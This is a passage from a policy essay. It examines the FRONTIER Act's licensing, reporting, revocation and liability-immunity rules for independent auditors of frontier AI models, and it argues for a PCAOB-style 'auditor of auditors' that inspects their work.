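- the technical qualifications of its own staff and its subcontractors' staff

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses carry acceptable risk. Panels of outside experts could advise. IVOs would also have to report where their money comes from and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

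The bill doesn't require anyone to watch an applicant work or to test it on a model with known flaws. The regulations could and should add such a requirement, because a well-written plan is weak evidence that its author can carry it out.

The definition of acceptable risk is also a problem. It counts a developer's safety measures as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, weighing each by its likelihood and size. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. An IVO that estimated 1% would pass the model, and one that estimated 3% would fail it. This disagreement is much larger than those between auditors over the refund agent's daily limit, and no existing test could settle which IVO was right.

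The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 bans outsourcing. The IVO remains fully responsible for the result, and the subcontractor must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Allowing subcontracting seems sensible for such a broad job, since few organisations employ experts in biology and cyberattacks as well as corporate governance.

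### Reports and repeat assessments

At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix the problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the proposed fixes were enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to issue a supplementary report within a week. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the model.

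The IVO itself couldn't stop a release, because the bill doesn't require a favourable report before a developer deploys a model. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire, cooperate with or respond to an IVO, but not simply for rejecting its advice.

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Most private schemes lack this power or rarely use it. However, the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the repeat, and an organisation that missed a flaw once could easily miss it again. The bill also doesn't set a minimum number of repeats, whereas the Gujarat experiment did.

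Repeating an assessment also requires good evidence from the original. The bill requires IVOs to keep their reports and supporting materials for five years. The rule is weaker for the yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, because the developer may stop the auditor from copying or keeping documents. A reviewer checking that audit might then have to ask the developer for the evidence. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

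### Revocation and immunity

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of the following:

- Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified have failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
- Technology has made its methods obsolete.
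- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

As an exception to the rule on failed models, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the model failed because the developer ignored the advice. The exception wouldn't cover an IVO that did careful work but missed a flaw nobody could have foreseen.

The bill is far more lenient about lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO for the losses as long as it had a licence when it assessed the model. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which plaintiffs would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency medicines. The definition covers only people who intentionally do wrong despite an obvious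 and serious risk, so recklessness wouldn't be enough. If a model destroyed $10 billion of property without seriously hurting anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO even if it had lied.

These two parts of the bill are in tension. An honest mistake can put an IVO out of business, but the most it can lose for gross carelessness is its licence. The immunity even appears to cover assessments an IVO made before its licence was revoked for a misleading plan, because it was still licensed at the time.

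There is a good argument for some immunity. The damage from a single catastrophe could exceed the value of any audit firm many times over, so without protection few firms might enter the market and insurers might refuse to cover them. The threat of a lawsuit may also deter less than it seems. Suppose an IVO could save $2 million by skipping a round of tests, and that this would raise the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected damage to everyone else is $10 million. The IVO's own expected loss is much smaller:

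| What the IVO could lose | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A licence worth $50 million, after a disaster | 0.1% | $50,000 |
| The same licence and all its other assets, worth $100 million, after a disaster and a lawsuit | 0.1% | $150,000 |
| The licence, after a repeat assessment exposes the skipped tests | 10% | $5 million |

Only the last threat outweighs the $2 million saving. The 10% is the detection rate from the earlier example of a scheme owner that repeats audits, and using it here assumes that the government always revokes the licence. When disasters are rare, frequent checks therefore deter careless work better than lawsuits or revocation after a disaster. If Congress grants immunity, it has more reason to require the repeat audits that the bill only allows.

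Revocation may also be too severe to use. The Under Secretary would have to conclude that a model already in use was unacceptably dangerous and that a plan the office had approved hadn't worked. IVOs would have a reason to recommend every fix they could think of, so they could later blame the developer for ignoring one. Important recommendations would then be easier to miss among the trivial ones.

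The regulations could add penalties lighter than revocation, because the bill tells the Under Secretary to specify when an IVO must take corrective action. Congress could also make immunity depend on the quality of the work, so that an IVO that skipped tests in its own plan would face lawsuits as well as revocation. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, but warn against creating a "liability gap".

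### The bill after the elections

LegiScan's tracking page for the July bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The latest action it records is the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Its ideas are still alive. After the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, is still in talks with her but is not formally on the new bill. They describe two rivals:

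- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. It also relies on IVOs.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models directly. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers to deal with catastrophic risks, and would probably have blocked Illinois's rule. The three newer bills do not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer might therefore need both an auditor that meets Illinois's criteria and a federally licensed one, though the same firm could probably fill both roles.

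Any of these bills would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Auditors also have an interest in the outcome. Capitol Releases quotes a policy director at AVERI, the auditing institute that took part in Google's double-blind tests, praising the July bill's "strong auditing provisions". Those provisions would guarantee a market for the kind of work AVERI does.

### An auditor of auditors

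A licensing office can decide who enters the market without knowing much about the quality of ordinary audits. This became clear in US financial auditing in 2001 and 2002, when Enron and WorldCom collapsed after their auditors had approved misleading accounts. At the time, accountants mostly reviewed one another's work. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees.

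Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a similar non-profit for auditors of the most advanced AI. It would write its own standards and could move at the speed of the private sector, while final approval from the government would make the standards legitimate. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and special endorsements, so that a firm could qualify to assess cybersecurity, for example, without claiming to understand biology.

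The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select most audits because of some risk, such as a client in a troubled industry, and some at random. They concentrate on the hardest parts of each audit. For a software company, they might read the auditor's working papers on revenue, ask the team how it tested the sales figures and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The firm can respond before the PCAOB publishes its report. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

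An AI version could work similarly. Inspectors might choose ten audits of agents that handle money, then regrade and rerun a sample of each test.

In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, PCAOB inspectors concluded that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% for the four largest firms. These rates don't measure how many company accounts were wrong, because an auditor can approve accurate accounts without doing enough work. They also don't represent all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. Still, financial auditors are licensed, have decades of standards to follow, and know that an inspector may read their files, so AI auditors are unlikely to do better.

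### Does inspection improve audits?

Some of the best evidence comes from foreign audit firms whose clients sell shares in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these firms, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that didn't. The auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

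*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the PCAOB began inspecting audit firms, which suggests that investors trusted the reported profits more.

Neither study is an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, and investors can trust figures that are wrong. But the studies' results are consistent even though they use different evidence. Lamoreaux's results also suggest that firms take more care when an inspection is merely possible, so inspecting a few firms could make many others more careful.

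Inspections stop working if firms know in advance which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. They used the lists to review and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges over this and over cheating in training exams. The risk would be at least as great in AI, where experts already move often between companies, auditors and government. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles.

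The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, so the PCAOB survived. The SEC has since replaced its leaders and cut its budget. A similar body overseeing AI auditors could face the same treatment, especially if it criticised powerful companies.

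### Too few experts, slow rules and closed markets

The most obvious objection is that governments lack people with the necessary skills. An engineer who can find hidden flaws in an advanced model could earn several times a civil servant's salary at an AI company. An inspector who knows less than the auditors may accept bad work or insist on pointless paperwork.

Civil service pay limits are a good reason to put the inspectors in a separate non-profit like the PCAOB, which isn't bound by them and raises its money through fees on listed companies and brokers. Much of an inspector's job takes less skill than attacking an AI system to test it. A careful accountant could notice that a testing team had skipped part of its plan. But judging whether the team's attacks were any good takes someone who can write better ones, so a regulator would still need a few excellent testers. It could borrow some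 from universities or AI safety institutes for each inspection.

Critics also argue that rules can't keep up with AI. Illinois's first audits will begin at least 18 months after the governor signed the law, and the EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems by a year or more. A regulation that listed particular attacks would be out of date before it took effect. To avoid this, the FRONTIER Act leaves the methods to each IVO's plan and makes obsolete methods a ground for revocation. That could work well if an IVO can change its plan quickly. If every new attack needed the Under Secretary's approval, the IVO would have to choose between using old methods and departing from its plan, and it could lose its licence for either.

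The third complaint is that licensing favours established firms over new ones, because applying is expensive and established firms can more easily hire lawyers and prove their experience. Something similar happened in financial auditing. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after Congress tightened the rules. However, those firms tended to be worse than the ones that stayed, and their former clients seem to have received stricter audits from their new auditors, so the exits were partly a benefit.

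AI auditing has far fewer firms. If licensing left only two, a developer could hardly change auditors and the regulator could hardly punish either firm. The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first licensed one had room for clients. This protects them from a requirement they could not meet, but it also means they would never have to hire an IVO if no firm qualified for a licence. Provisional licences for small firms, limited to one kind of risk and followed by early inspections, would let more of them enter the market.
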